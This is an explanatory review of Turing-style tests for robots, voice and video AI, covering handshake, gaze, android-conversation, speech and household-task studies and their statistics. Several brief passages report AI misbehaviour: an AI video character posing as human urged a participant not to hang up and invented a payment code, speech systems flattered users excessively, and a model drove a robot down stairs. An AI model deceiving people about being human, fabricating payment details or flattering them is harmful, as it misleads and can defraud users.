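In Barcelona, H was 18/68, or about 0.265, and F was 15/68, or about 0.221. Their z values are −0.63 and −0.77, so d′ is about 0.14 and c is about 0.70. At that d′, even a judge with no bias would be right only about 53% of the time. The bias of 0.70 is large and accounts for most of the pattern in the table.

Hriscu and colleagues also found that participants misjudged human operators significantly more often than they misjudged the program. This follows from the same bias and doesn't show that participants could tell the two apart, because people who nearly always answer "AI" will make most of their mistakes about humans.

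If judges are wrong more often than right, d′ falls below zero, as it would for those who picked GPT-4.5 over real people 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen treat a rate significantly above 50% as stronger evidence of a pass, while Rahimov and colleagues argue that a machine should never be judged human more often than real people are, and that such a result means the experiment was flawed. But the 73% can still be an accurate measurement if the judges misunderstand how people write.

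The Barcelona figures describe the participants as a group. Each person met only one kind of operator, so H and F come from different people. If the more suspicious people happened to get the human operators, they would have lowered H and hidden some of the group's ability to tell humans from AI. Having every participant meet both kinds of operator and say which was human would avoid this problem and prevent anyone from answering "AI" both times.

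Forced choices have their own biases. When Zhao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, it tended to choose whichever answer came first. The wording of the question also matters. Human judges were better at distinguishing people from GPT-5 when they had to pick the AI's answer (d′ = 0.77) than when they had to pick the human's (d′ = 0.27).

### The same robot can pass and fail

Whether IVO's program passed depends on the rule:

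| Pass criterion | Result in Barcelona | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judges' accuracy is not significantly above 50% | 52% | Pass |
| Most judges say a human is in control | 22% for the program | Fail |
| The program is called human about as often as the human operators are | 22% against 26% | Close, but the sample is small |

Zhang, Etesam and Lim proposed the second rule for their one-minute test, but the human operators would have failed it too, with 26%. A rule that real people can't satisfy measures the judges' expectations more than the machine. The first rule can be too easy, because a strong bias towards either answer pulls accuracy towards 50% and helps the machine pass. Comparing the program's rate with the human operators' rate avoids both problems, but researchers still have to decide how close the two rates must be.

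### Why failing to beat chance does not prove equivalence

Hriscu and colleagues tested whether their participants did better than chance and got a p-value of 0.334, which means that if everyone had been guessing, they would have got at least 71 answers right about a third of the time. The result is therefore compatible with guessing, but also with a modest ability to tell the difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no difference but never for it.

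This makes small experiments easier for a machine to pass. With only ten judgments, judges could be right eight times and the machine would still pass at the usual 5% level. A researcher could therefore get a pass by recruiting too few judges.

Jones and Bergen acknowledged this problem and included the old chatbot ELIZA partly to address it. A robot experiment could likewise run a deliberately crude program in the same body, though Hriscu and colleagues did not do this. Such a comparison would show only that judges notice big differences. Rahimov and colleagues also point out that almost a quarter of Jones and Bergen's judges picked ELIZA as the human, and they take this as a sign that the set-up was poor.

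Equivalence testing is a more direct solution. Researchers decide how big a difference would have to be to matter, then test whether the data rule out differences that large in either direction. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends choosing these limits before collecting the data, because anyone who has seen the results can pick limits that give the answer they want.

Suppose researchers had agreed in advance that accuracy between 40% and 60% is close enough to guessing. In the standard procedure, they would check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. If the 136 judgments in Barcelona were independent, the interval would run from about 45% to 59%, and the robot would narrowly pass.

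Each participant made four judgments, so the judgments were not independent. Someone who decided in the first round that the operator was an AI probably thought so in the second round too, especially as the operator's voice and pace stayed the same. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, warns that treating repeated observations as independent can make an analysis meaningless.

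*Violating the normality assumption may be the lesser of two evils* gives an example of how counting related observations as independent can make a result look far more precise than it is. A butterfly lands on one kind of plant and lays 50 eggs, then lands on another kind and lays 50 more. The butterfly made only two choices, so its preference for the first plant could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Counting each egg as a separate choice gives 100 observations and wrongly narrows that range to between about 40% and 60%.

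The Barcelona experiment is a milder case. With N judgments in total, m from each person and a correlation of ρ between one person's judgments, the experiment is worth roughly this many independent judgments:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If a participant's four answers were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and all 136 judgments would count separately. If each participant were right in all four rounds or wrong in all four, ρ would be 1 and the judgments would count as only 34, one per person. The confidence interval would then run from about 38% to 66%, well outside the limits. Even with ρ at 0.5, it would run from about 41% to 63%. So the data can't rule out that people would identify the operator correctly 60% of the time or more. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only one judgment from each of their 3,824 participants.

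Li and colleagues ran an equivalence test on their humanoid robot. Fifty people watched eight recorded clips and rated each one on a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). The average ratings for human and AI control differed by 0.34 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.98 to 1.67. This interval lies within the equivalence limits of ±2 points, so they report that the two were practically equivalent.

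This is better evidence than a failure to beat chance, but it covers only eight clips, each about 5 to 40 seconds long, and viewers couldn't interact with the robot. Recruiting more viewers would make the result for those clips more precise, but only more clips could show whether it holds for other conversations. Li and colleagues also don't explain why they chose 2 points as the limit.

Even a large, careful equivalence test may show only that the judges missed a difference. Zhao and colleagues found that a simple statistical model could tell GPT-5's answers from people's about 92% of the time, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling the answers apart, with a d′ of about 2.

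In the Barcelona experiment's concierge task, human operators averaged 10 to 12 exchanges with a participant per round, while the program averaged fewer than 6. Someone with the records of both could probably have told them apart better than chance by counting exchanges, but each participant had met only one kind of operator and so couldn't compare the two.

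## What have tests of robot movement, gaze and conversation found?

The robot test in Barcelona mainly compared words rather than movement. Other researchers have isolated one kind of behaviour, such as a handshake, a glance or a button press, and asked judges whether a person was controlling it. In some of these experiments, a person controlled the machine part of the time. In others, the researchers only told the judges that a person was sometimes in control, which limits what a high score can show.

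### Handshakes

A handshake makes a good small test because both people push and respond at the same time. In Nautilus' *Man or Machine?*, Ilana Nisky and colleagues describe a version in which the judge holds a stylus attached to a motorised device, rather than a robot hand, and a second volunteer holds another. The devices pass movements back and forth, so the judge can feel the other person shaking. In some handshakes, a program generates the force instead. The judge shakes hands twice and says which handshake felt more human.

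If judges always spot the person, every program scores zero and researchers can't tell which one came closest. Nisky and colleagues therefore also blend the two forces. With a human share of α, the judge feels:

$$F = \alpha F_{\text{human}} + (1-\alpha) F_{\text{program}}$$

One of the two handshakes is always a half-and-half blend of the person and a simple reference program. The other blends the person with the program under test, and its human share varies from 0 to 1. The researchers find the human share at which both handshakes feel equally human, then subtract 0.5 to get the "point of subjective equality", or PSE. The human-likeness grade is 0.5 − PSE, limited to the range 0 to 1.

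Suppose a new program feels as human as the half-and-half blend when the person supplies 30% of the force. The PSE is −0.2 and the grade is 0.7. If the person has to supply 70%, the grade is 0.3. The grade depends on the reference program, so a grade of 0.7 doesn't mean that the program is 70% human. A program gets the top grade if it feels as human as the half-and-half blend when the person supplies none of the force, so it can get that grade without being mistaken for a person.

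In another version, the judge compares the program with a person whose handshake has artificial shaking mixed in. The more shaking it takes before the person's handshake feels no more human than the program's, the lower the program's grade. In this version, a grade of 1 means that the program's handshake felt as human as a person's with no shaking added.

Nisky and colleagues tried the tests with 30 volunteers, in five pairs for each version. Each judge assessed each of three very simple programs 80 times. One behaved like a spring, one behaved like a spring with a damper, and one shook irregularly regardless of what the judge did. When judges compared a program directly with a person, they almost always recognised the person, so none of the programs came close to passing.

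The blended and noisy versions did separate the programs, and both ranked the plain spring last. But the irregular rhythm came first in the blended version and the damped spring in the noisy one. Nisky and colleagues suggest that people who usually lead a handshake may prefer a partner that follows, while people who usually follow may prefer one with a rhythm of its own. That could be right, but a different group of five people judged each version, so the rankings may differ because of the judges or the tests.

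*Toward perceiving robots as humans* (Avraham, Nisky and colleagues, 2012) used the noisy version to compare three more elaborate programs. One recorded the judge's movement and played it back, another simulated muscles, and the third used machine learning. According to Ben-Gurion University's *A Turing like Handshake Test*, the playback and machine-learning programs felt more human to the ten judges than the muscle simulation did. Better settings might have improved the simulation.

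A stylus that moves up and down is much simpler than a hand. Prasad, Stock-Homburg and Peters (2021), in *Human-Robot Handshaking*, point out that nobody yet knew how well handshake tests using such a stylus would work on more complex robots. They also describe experiments in which a person operated a robot arm that had a rod for a hand. Those handshakes averaged only 6.8 out of 10 for human-likeness, so the equipment made even a real person seem less human. Stock-Homburg, Peters and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Handshake Turing Test for anthropomorphic Robots*, proposed a test for an android's hand, mainly to assess the hardware.

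A robot with a better hand would still have to match its partner's rhythm. In the studies that Prasad and colleagues review, handshakes between people lasted about 0.7 to 4 seconds on average, depending on the occasion and the pair. Some robots adjust to the other person's rhythm as they shake, but even the fastest of these needed more than a few seconds to do so, by which time most people would have let go.

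### Moving together

People sometimes mistake a machine for a human partner but still work less well with it than with a person. *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, a review of research on touch, describes an experiment by Reed and Peshkin in which participants used a two-handled crank to reach a target on a display. A hidden motor acted as the partner while a confederate of the researchers was present. Ten of the 11 participants thought they were working with a person, probably in part because they could see someone who might be turning the other handle. However, Nisky and colleagues note that participants working with the motor did not perform as well as pairs of people.

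In *For Motion Assistance Humans Prefer to Rely on a Robot*, participants could not tell a robot partner from human partners, though they easily recognised a third kind of assistance as robotic. They placed both the robot partner and the human partners on the "human" side of the scale about as often as on the "robot" side. The researchers suggest this may be because all the interactions went through a robotic device.

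Participants did better in *A dual recurrent neural network model of human-like motion for artificial agents*, which used a mirror game in virtual reality. They correctly identified whether their partner was a person or the program in about 74% of interactions. Two participants were right every time, and six were wrong most of the time. Differences in acceleration affected the number of errors, and the researchers suspect that participants noticed that the program had difficulty keeping up rapid changes of speed.

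Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, tested handwriting. They collected 3,142 examples of letters from 22 people and trained a simulated robot arm to reproduce the position, timing and pressure of the pen. Another 21 people watched the arm write and rated each letter on a scale from the original font (0) to human writing (100), giving an average of 71.5. But the raters judged the finished letter as well as the movement, and they said that the position and order of the strokes mattered most. The test also included no letters written directly by people, so we don't know how real handwriting would have scored.

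Kenan and colleagues tested an arm rather than a whole body. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested a humanoid that used gestures, but viewers also heard its voice and saw its face, so the experiment can't show how convincing the movement was by itself.

### Gaze

Pfeiffer, Timmermans and colleagues (2011), in *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, limited the interaction to gaze. Each participant faced a virtual character on a screen with a grey square on either side. The participant chose a square by looking at it, and about half a second later the character looked at either the same square or the other one. After six choices, the participant judged whether a person or a program had controlled the character's eyes. Each participant completed 56 of these six-choice rounds, and the character followed their gaze between zero and six times per round.

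A confederate posed as the human partner, sitting about four metres away behind a room divider in front of a second eye-tracker, but a program controlled the character in every round. The experiment therefore shows what people expect a person's gaze to be like, not how well they recognise a real person's gaze.

In all, 128 volunteers took part in five experiments. In the first, the researchers described the partner as unaware that the participant was trying to tell a person from a program. The more often the character followed participants' gaze, the more often they judged it human.

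In the second experiment, participants believed that their partner was cooperating to make the decision easy and that both could earn extra money. A character that always looked the other way now seemed human, as did one that always followed the participant's gaze. Participants were least likely to answer "human" when the character mixed the two. This makes sense because a helpful person who can communicate only with their eyes could signal clearly by doing the same thing every time.

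In the third experiment, participants believed their partner was competing with them and would earn more by fooling them. How often the character followed their gaze no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only 21 participants, a small effect could have gone undetected, but the pattern was clearly different from the one with a cooperative partner.

The same eye movements could therefore make a character seem more or less human, depending on what participants believed about the partner. Judges in other tests may also look for different things depending on whether they think the human candidate is trying to help them.

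Many participants expected a person either always to follow their gaze or always to avoid it, and counted how often it happened. To test whether the results depended on such deliberate strategies, Pfeiffer and colleagues repeated the naive and cooperative experiments, but had participants add up six numbers that appeared on the squares during each round. The overall patterns hardly changed, which suggests that people also form these judgements without much conscious reasoning.

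### Reaction times

People can use the timing of a robot's movement to tell whether a program or a person is controlling it, even when the movement itself is the same in both cases. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, describe experiments in which a robot pointed or looked towards something on a screen. Sometimes it moved after a fixed delay, and sometimes a person's key presses set the delay. Participants distinguished the two better than chance, although they were not aware of which cues they used.

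In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) gave a program more human timing. Participants came in pairs and performed a "joint Simon task" with the humanoid robot iCub beside them. In this kind of task, two partners press their own buttons in response to different signals, such as a red and a green square, and ignore where on the screen the signal appears. Either a program or the other member of the pair, who was in another room, pressed iCub's button. The program's reaction times stayed within the range of human variability, but their distribution didn't have a human shape. For instance, a program might draw reaction times evenly from that range, whereas people's tend to bunch together, with a few much slower ones.

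Participants recognised the human operator more often than chance, but Ciardo and colleagues report that iCub passed "our variation of a nonverbal Turing test" when the program controlled it. These results can both be true if participants were better at recognising the person than the program. In an invented example, judges answer "human" in 60% of the human-controlled rounds and 50% of the program-controlled ones. They are guessing about the program, but they can still tell the two apart slightly (d′ is about 0.25). A pass on the program's rounds alone is therefore a weaker result than a finding that the two were indistinguishable.

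The task was also extremely narrow. iCub had to press a button at a believable moment, but it didn't have to hold a conversation, handle an object or decide what to do next. The result supports Ciardo and colleagues' modest conclusion that people might use the range of variability as a hint that a human is in control. It is not evidence that iCub would seem human at anything else.

### Conversation with an android

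*A study of interactive robot architecture through the practical implementation* (Minato, Sakai and colleagues, 2022) tested a much richer interaction. Its android, ERICA, looks very much like a woman and can move its head, lips, face, eyes and upper body. It sat in a lounge and talked to people for about ten minutes, as if meeting them for the first time. At the time, even the latest chatbots tended to lose track of a conversation after 10 to 30 turns, so the researchers wrote 80 scripts on 25 topics, such as where the visitor had come from and which books they liked.

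The android also needed rules for when to speak. After a script ended, it waited for a time $T_w$ before choosing another topic:

$$T_w = T_h - C_r S_r$$

Here $T_h$ is how long the visitor paused before speaking the last time there was a silence, $S_r$ is the priority the android currently gives itself over the visitor, and $C_r$ is a constant. If the visitor had paused for two seconds and the last term was half a second, the android would wait a second and a half. When a visitor interrupted, the android could change the subject, or finish what it was saying and return to the visitor's question later.

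The researchers told 25 people that the android sometimes acted by itself and sometimes had a remote human operator, but it acted by itself in every conversation. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought a person had been controlling it, and 12 of the 25 felt to some degree that someone had. Those who thought it was autonomous cited awkward turn-taking and badly timed "backchannels", the nods and small sounds that show someone is listening.

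Minato and colleagues conclude that the android behaved in a humanlike way in this limited situation. Twelve out of 25 is impressive for handwritten scripts, but the study had no conversations controlled by a person for comparison, so we can't tell how well the android did. It did very well if participants would have given a real operator the same ratings, but much worse if nearly all of them would have recognised an operator. Participants had also just heard that remote control was one of only two possibilities, so some may have been guessing. With so few people, the true proportion could be anywhere from about 30% to 67%.

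Language models have since made it much easier to keep a conversation on track, but they don't automatically solve the problem of timing.

### A robot dog and a test in stages

In *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, people watched or interacted with AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and tried to work out whether a person or a program was controlling it. Unlike the gaze and android experiments, this one used both kinds of control. The researchers ran three versions of the test and found that participants were guessing. They concluded that people had too little experience with robots to judge AIBO's behaviour accurately.

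The judges' inexperience is a plausible explanation, but AIBO's limited body may also have made the human operator seem less human. Letting judges practise with feedback could separate the two explanations. If they improved, inexperience was at least part of the problem, but if they were still guessing after many rounds, the body probably hid the difference.

The researchers also conclude that people don't yet have enough experience with artificial agents to treat them as morally valuable. This conclusion goes well beyond the result, because people can care about a dog, or a robot dog, without being able to say what controls it.

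Strathearn and Ma (2021), in *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, have a more ambitious goal, a robot that people can't distinguish from a human even when they see it. They propose testing its appearance, movement, voice and embodied AI in stages. This is a proposed method, not a robot that has passed. (Minato and colleagues also call their test a "multimodal Turing test", but theirs was a single conversation.)

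Testing in stages would help engineers find out what is wrong. If people find a robot unsettling, the cause could be its skin, walk or voice, and a single verdict on the whole robot wouldn't reveal which. Strathearn and Ma particularly want to study the "uncanny valley", the idea that robots that look almost human can seem creepier than plainly mechanical ones.

But a robot could pass each stage and still fail when the tested features are combined. Wykowska and colleagues discuss an android that looked human but moved mechanically, and a brain-imaging study that linked this mismatch to unusual brain activity in people watching the android. A voice that is convincing by itself can also seem wrong for the robot's face. The final stage would therefore need to test the whole robot.

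### Which cues drove the verdicts?

The most common cue is how a machine responds to the judge's behaviour. Judges favoured a handshake program that copied their movements and a face that followed their gaze, and they noticed when an android spoke at the wrong moment. One explanation, from Barone, Bedia and Gomila's *A Minimal Turing Test* (2020), is that people sense a live partner when their own movements and the other's appear to depend on each other within a very short time.

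The evidence for this is uneven. Pfeiffer and colleagues varied how often the character followed people's gaze, so they can show that this changed the verdicts. Minato and colleagues relied on what participants said afterwards, which is weaker evidence because people don't always know why they reached a verdict. Responding to the judge is also not always enough to seem human, since the plain spring responded to every movement and still came last in the handshake tests.

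Human-like irregularity probably helps too, but the evidence comes mainly from robots that pressed buttons, pointed or moved their eyes. A program can also produce many of these cues easily. For example, a robot can follow someone's gaze six times out of six using a camera and a simple rule, without understanding what the person is looking at.

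## Can AI pass as human by voice or on video?

So far, AI systems have passed as human less easily by voice or on video than in typed chat. Judges have more chances to notice something odd because they hear tone and rhythm as well as words, and on video they also see a face move.

### Nine systems in a speech test

*Human or Machine?* tested speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. In a recording studio, 28 volunteers from ten countries and regions talked to nine of these systems about everyday matters such as exam grades or a holiday. The conversations were in English or Chinese and lasted 20 to 60 seconds. The researchers also collected conversations between two people, and made artificial conversations from written scripts using two text-to-speech programs.

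The judges were 397 people who played an online game. They listened to a recording, decided whether the second speaker was a person or a machine, and earned points for correct answers. In 2,968 judgments, they called the second speaker human at these rates:

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 87% | 70% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
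| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |
| Nari (text-to-speech) | 38% | not tested |
| Spark (text-to-speech) | 26% | 37% |

To pass, a system had to be judged human more than 50% of the time, and none came close. Real people did so in both languages, unlike the human operators in Barcelona. With both languages combined, judges called real people human 70.3% of the time and the nine systems 16% of the time. The judges' sensitivity in telling them apart (d′) was therefore about 1.5, compared with 0.14 in Barcelona, and they had only a mild bias towards answering "machine".

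The 87% figure for English is less certain than it looks. The combined figure for real people is barely above the 70.0% for Chinese, so probably only a small share of those judgments were of English recordings.

### What gave the machines away

To find out why the systems failed, 36 graduate students in AI rated the second speaker on 18 features, from 1 (strongly machine-like) to 5 (strongly human-like). The systems scored close to people on remembering what the other speaker had said, logical coherence and pronunciation, but lower on rhythm, intonation and stress. They rarely said "um" or "probably", and their speech lacked breathing sounds. Their words conveyed less emotion than people's, and their voices even less.

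The systems' personas were also unconvincing, because they agreed, thanked and apologised too much and talked as if they were writing. For example, when someone mentioned a five-day trip to Korea, a system might respond as though this were a brilliant idea.

The text-to-speech recordings support part of this diagnosis. Many of their scripts were lightly edited from real conversations, yet judges called the speaker human only 36% of the time, so human wording was not enough to make an artificial voice convincing. But 36% is more than twice the rate for the nine systems, which suggests those systems had problems beyond the sound of their voices. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers cloned the volunteers' voices and added background noise to make the text-to-speech recordings more natural.

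The ratings may be biased, because three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed them and changed 29% of them by an average of two points. Someone who knows that a voice is artificial may be quicker to hear its rhythm as mechanical. The researchers trained an automatic judge on the ratings and found that the experts' changes raised its accuracy from 88% to 96%. But accuracy could also rise if the changes reflected the experts' knowledge of which speakers were machines, so the gain doesn't show that the new ratings describe the voices better.

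Without such training, nine existing AI models averaged 45% accuracy on the same recordings, compared with 73% for people.

### Did the design help the machines?

Most of the design choices made the test easier for the machines. Judges heard recordings and couldn't ask anything, and the volunteers in the studio were holding a natural conversation rather than trying to expose a machine. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues, 2022) shows how much asking questions can matter. Its judges were right about 57% of the time when they read finished text conversations, but 100% of the time when they could question a person and GPT-3.5 directly. The live test gave judges other clues, though, because the people typed on phones and their replies differed from the model's in length and timing.

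People who suspect they are dealing with an AI can often ask questions to check, but the judges in the speech test could not. *RealityTest* (2026) describes situations such as a message from "Charlie", who wants a monthly donation to a children's charity, and has people write or say what they would ask next to find out whether Charlie is an AI.

The researchers also removed conversations in which a system revealed that it was an AI, answered in the wrong language or became openly aggressive. In a live test, the first two failures would usually have given the machine away. If such failures made up a quarter of all conversations, for example, a 16% pass rate in the rest would mean 12% overall.

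Evening out the pauses probably also helped the systems, because it hid slow replies. It would have hurt only a system whose own timing was better than the adjusted timing. The researchers also made the real people sound more like machines by dropping many human conversations with interruptions, which most of the systems couldn't imitate.

The systems may have done worse because they received only a short spoken instruction to play a friend, a taxi driver or some other role, whereas the most successful text models had a detailed persona. A better persona might have reduced the flattery, but probably wouldn't have fixed the rhythm.

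The systems failed despite so much help, which is convincing evidence that they can't pass as human. A pass under the same conditions would have been weak evidence that they could fool anyone on the phone.

The judgments date from September 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover newer voice models. Two newer tests measure other abilities, and a voice agent could do well on both and still sound artificial. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents that can listen and speak at the same time complete tasks, follow rules and take turns well. *InteractionBench* (2026) measures timing and task accuracy, among other things.

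There is some evidence that an emotional voice is no longer a reliable sign of a human speaker. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people listened to clips of scam calls and often took emotionally expressive AI voices for human and restrained human voices for AI. The study was small and used clips rather than conversations, but it suggests that AI can pass as human by matching how listeners expect a person to sound.

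### Recorded video

The company HeyGen tested its own video generator in *Avatar V* (2026). The program uses a short video of a real person to produce new footage of them talking. Three trained annotators each saw 18 pairs of videos, one generated and one real, and tried to pick the real one. They were right in 42 of 54 judgments, or 77.8%.

HeyGen also reports that at least one of the three was fooled in 11 of the 18 pairs, or 61.1%. This sounds much more impressive, but it follows largely from having three annotators. If each is right 77.8% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong about a pair is:

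$$1 - 0.778^3 \approx 0.53$$

That would be nine or ten pairs out of 18, so 11 is only slightly more than expected. With ten annotators of the same ability, the figure would rise to about 92%, even though the videos would be no more realistic.

The annotators made 12 errors across those 11 pairs, so only one pair can have had two errors. By majority vote, the generated video won one pair in 18. HeyGen used majority votes of three annotators when it compared Avatar V with competing products, and doing the same here would have summarized the results more fairly.

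HeyGen's benchmark also tested only the generated picture, because the sound came from a real recording. Avatar V received a higher confidence score than the real recordings on an automatic measure of lip synchronisation (8.97 against 7.93), but people could still usually tell the generated videos from the real ones.

How a character looks can also hide or expose unnatural movement. *Reality Check* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed people gestures on seven kinds of figure, from a stick figure to a detailed reconstruction of a real person. The detailed reconstruction produced the clearest difference between recorded human and computer-generated movement. A program whose movement passes as human on a stick figure might therefore fail on a realistic body.

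### Live video calls

On a live call, an AI character also has to listen and reply in time. For *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) recorded 200 people talking to AI characters for at least ten minutes each. Each character combined an artificial face and voice with a language model, and presented itself as human. Participants didn't know in advance that they would be talking to an AI. Some chatted casually, while others planned a party, made up a story or did a mock interview for a teaching job.

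Afterwards, the researchers revealed that it was an AI and asked participants how long they had taken to realise. In all, 80.5% said less than ten seconds, 13% said ten to thirty seconds, and 1% said they had never realised.

These figures probably overstate how quickly people became sure, because someone who has just learned the answer may remember a vague suspicion as certainty. At least one participant also answered inconsistently, reporting that they took more than five minutes but writing that the clues had been there from the start. The study had no calls with real people, so we can't tell how many participants would have suspected a person with a bad connection. A stronger test would include calls with real people and ask for a verdict before revealing anything.

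Even so, the participants' explanations make it likely that most of them did notice. They mentioned unnatural movement most often, followed by the voice and facial expressions. Surprisingly few mentioned the delay before replies, which averaged 3.8 seconds, compared with the usual quarter of a second or so in English conversation. The characters also had trouble ending calls, and one told a participant not to hang up and invented a payment code.

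Participants most often rated the characters' appearance, voice and words as "quite realistic". People can therefore find a character realistic and still know that it's an AI.

Participants relied mostly on how the characters looked and sounded, although the words gave software the best evidence. On one company's characters, the best text detector had an error rate of 8%, compared with 23% for the best audio detector and 33% for the best video detector. (These are the error rates at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common.)

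### Vision and language together

Zhang and colleagues collected answers from 549 people and 26 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks, then had 1,126 judges decide whether individual answers came from a person or a machine. For example, judges saw a photograph with a caption, three words naming objects in a picture, or a trace of where someone's eyes had moved.

Judges did only slightly better than chance on every task, even at recognising human eye movements. Their accuracy was between 53% and 58%, with human and AI answers weighted equally.

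But no single machine did all six tasks. A program called IVSN produced eye movements that judges took for a person's 57% of the time, but it can't write a caption or hold a conversation. The results show that different programs can imitate different parts of human behaviour, which is much easier than building one machine that can see something and talk about it convincingly.

In the caption task, Zhang and colleagues found that a model called BLIP was better at passing as human than one called GIT, even though GIT wrote better captions according to standard automatic measures.

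### Experienced judges and passes that expire

In the speech test, the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, probably because people who often talk to voice systems learn to recognise traits such as flat intonation and excessive agreement. Younger judges also did better, which the researchers attribute to more exposure to AI. Gender and education made little difference.

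Another explanation is that experienced judges were more suspicious. About two thirds of the test recordings had a machine as the second speaker, so someone who always answered "machine" would have been right about 67% of the time, more often than the least familiar group. Calculating d′ for each group would separate a tendency to answer "machine" from the ability to tell machines and humans apart.

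Hager and colleagues note that in the three-party text games, neither experience with AI nor age made a consistent difference. Perhaps voices have more stable features for people to learn than writing styles, which a persona prompt can easily change.

If experience improves judges' skill, a system that passes this year could fail next year without changing. The speech researchers expect passing to become harder as the public gets used to AI. New systems may also lose the traits people have learned to recognise, just as long answers stopped being a reliable sign of a chatbot. Playing the 2025 recordings to a new group of judges each year would show how fast people are learning, because the voices would stay the same.

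## What do tests of physical work measure?

The judges in the speech and video tests had to decide whether a person was talking. Someone with a dirty kitchen mostly wants it clean, so tests of physical work measure how well the job is done, and how human the worker seems matters little or not at all.

### A clean house, a cup of coffee and a bag of parts

Jim Fan, who co-leads a robotics group at the chip company NVIDIA, described one such test in a 2025 talk, *The Physical Turing Test*. You leave your house in a mess and come home to find it clean, with dinner on the table. If you can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work, the machine passes.

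Taken literally, Fan's test could fail a robot for doing too well. Lining up every book to the millimetre could reveal that a robot had done the work, much as perfect arithmetic would have given Turing's machine away. The result also depends on the human comparison, since matching a professional cleaner is harder than matching someone who rarely cleans. Fan gave an example without a pass criterion, so anyone running the test would have to choose the human comparison and decide how closely the judge may inspect the house.

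In the coffee test, usually attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters a home it has never seen and has to make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, then work out how to use that home's coffee machine. The test doesn't require comparing the robot with a human.

Robots can already do parts of this. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics had a robot prepare pour-over coffee, which took about four minutes per run. When the robot failed at either of two steps in handling the filter and simply tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. Adding a program that used the history of the failed attempt raised these numbers to 94 and 82. The trials tested how well the robot recovered from mistakes, but not whether it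 could find the coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

Charles Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, proposed a challenge in 2016 in which a robot builds things from a bag of parts. According to AI Magazine, Ortiz wanted to test language, perception, reasoning and action. In the first track, the robot builds a specified object by following spoken, written and illustrated instructions. In the second, it solves increasingly open-ended problems with toy blocks, such as building a house and then adding a garage. At the end of each track, the robot explains what it did.

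Nautilus describes a cooperative version, jokingly titled "The IKEA Challenge", in which the robot reads the instructions, picks the right piece and holds it in place while a human teammate turns the screw. A judge would have to watch the assembly rather than rely on the finished table, because a good teammate could build the table without any useful help from the robot.

### What the finished job leaves out

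Suppose two robots each leave a kitchen spotless. Someone who sees only the clean kitchen will give both the same verdict, even if one took twenty minutes and the other took five hours, broke a glass, nearly knocked a kettle onto the cat and got stuck behind the table until a technician freed it. The slower robot might also have failed three times the day before, with the technician putting the mess back each time so that it could try again.

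A real benchmark shows how this can happen. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025), in *Butter-Bench*, tested whether language models could run a household robot well enough to deliver butter. The robot was a small wheeled base with a camera and a laser scanner. It had no arms, because the researchers wanted to test the models' decisions and not the robot's grip. Each model tried each of six tasks five times. Three people also did the tasks by remote control, using the same tools through a web page and without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand. These are the success rates for the three best models and the people:

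| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the packages near the door | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the customer confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short steps | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
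| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 37% | 30% | 95% |

Gemini's lead over Claude is a single success in 30 trials, which could easily be chance. The gap between the models and the people is much too big to be chance. However, the models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% for route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line towards the kitchen, ignoring the walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot drifted around the corner. In the package task, Claude guessed correctly which bag held the butter, moved closer to check, got lost and gave up. It scored zero, the same as for a confident wrong answer, although a household would often want the robot to check first.

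The success rates also leave out some accidents. During testing, models drove the robot down stairs. In one case, a model trying to warn the researchers about the stairs moved the robot closer to photograph the stairs and drove it over the edge.

### Full marks and partial credit

The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) is a competition in which simulated robots attempt 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven virtual scenes. An earlier version, *BEHAVIOR* (2021), chose activities to match a survey of how people spend their time, so that the test would resemble real housework. The 2026 robot has wheels, two arms and three cameras. For each task, teams get 200 recordings of people operating the robot remotely, which add up to about 1,950 hours across all tasks.

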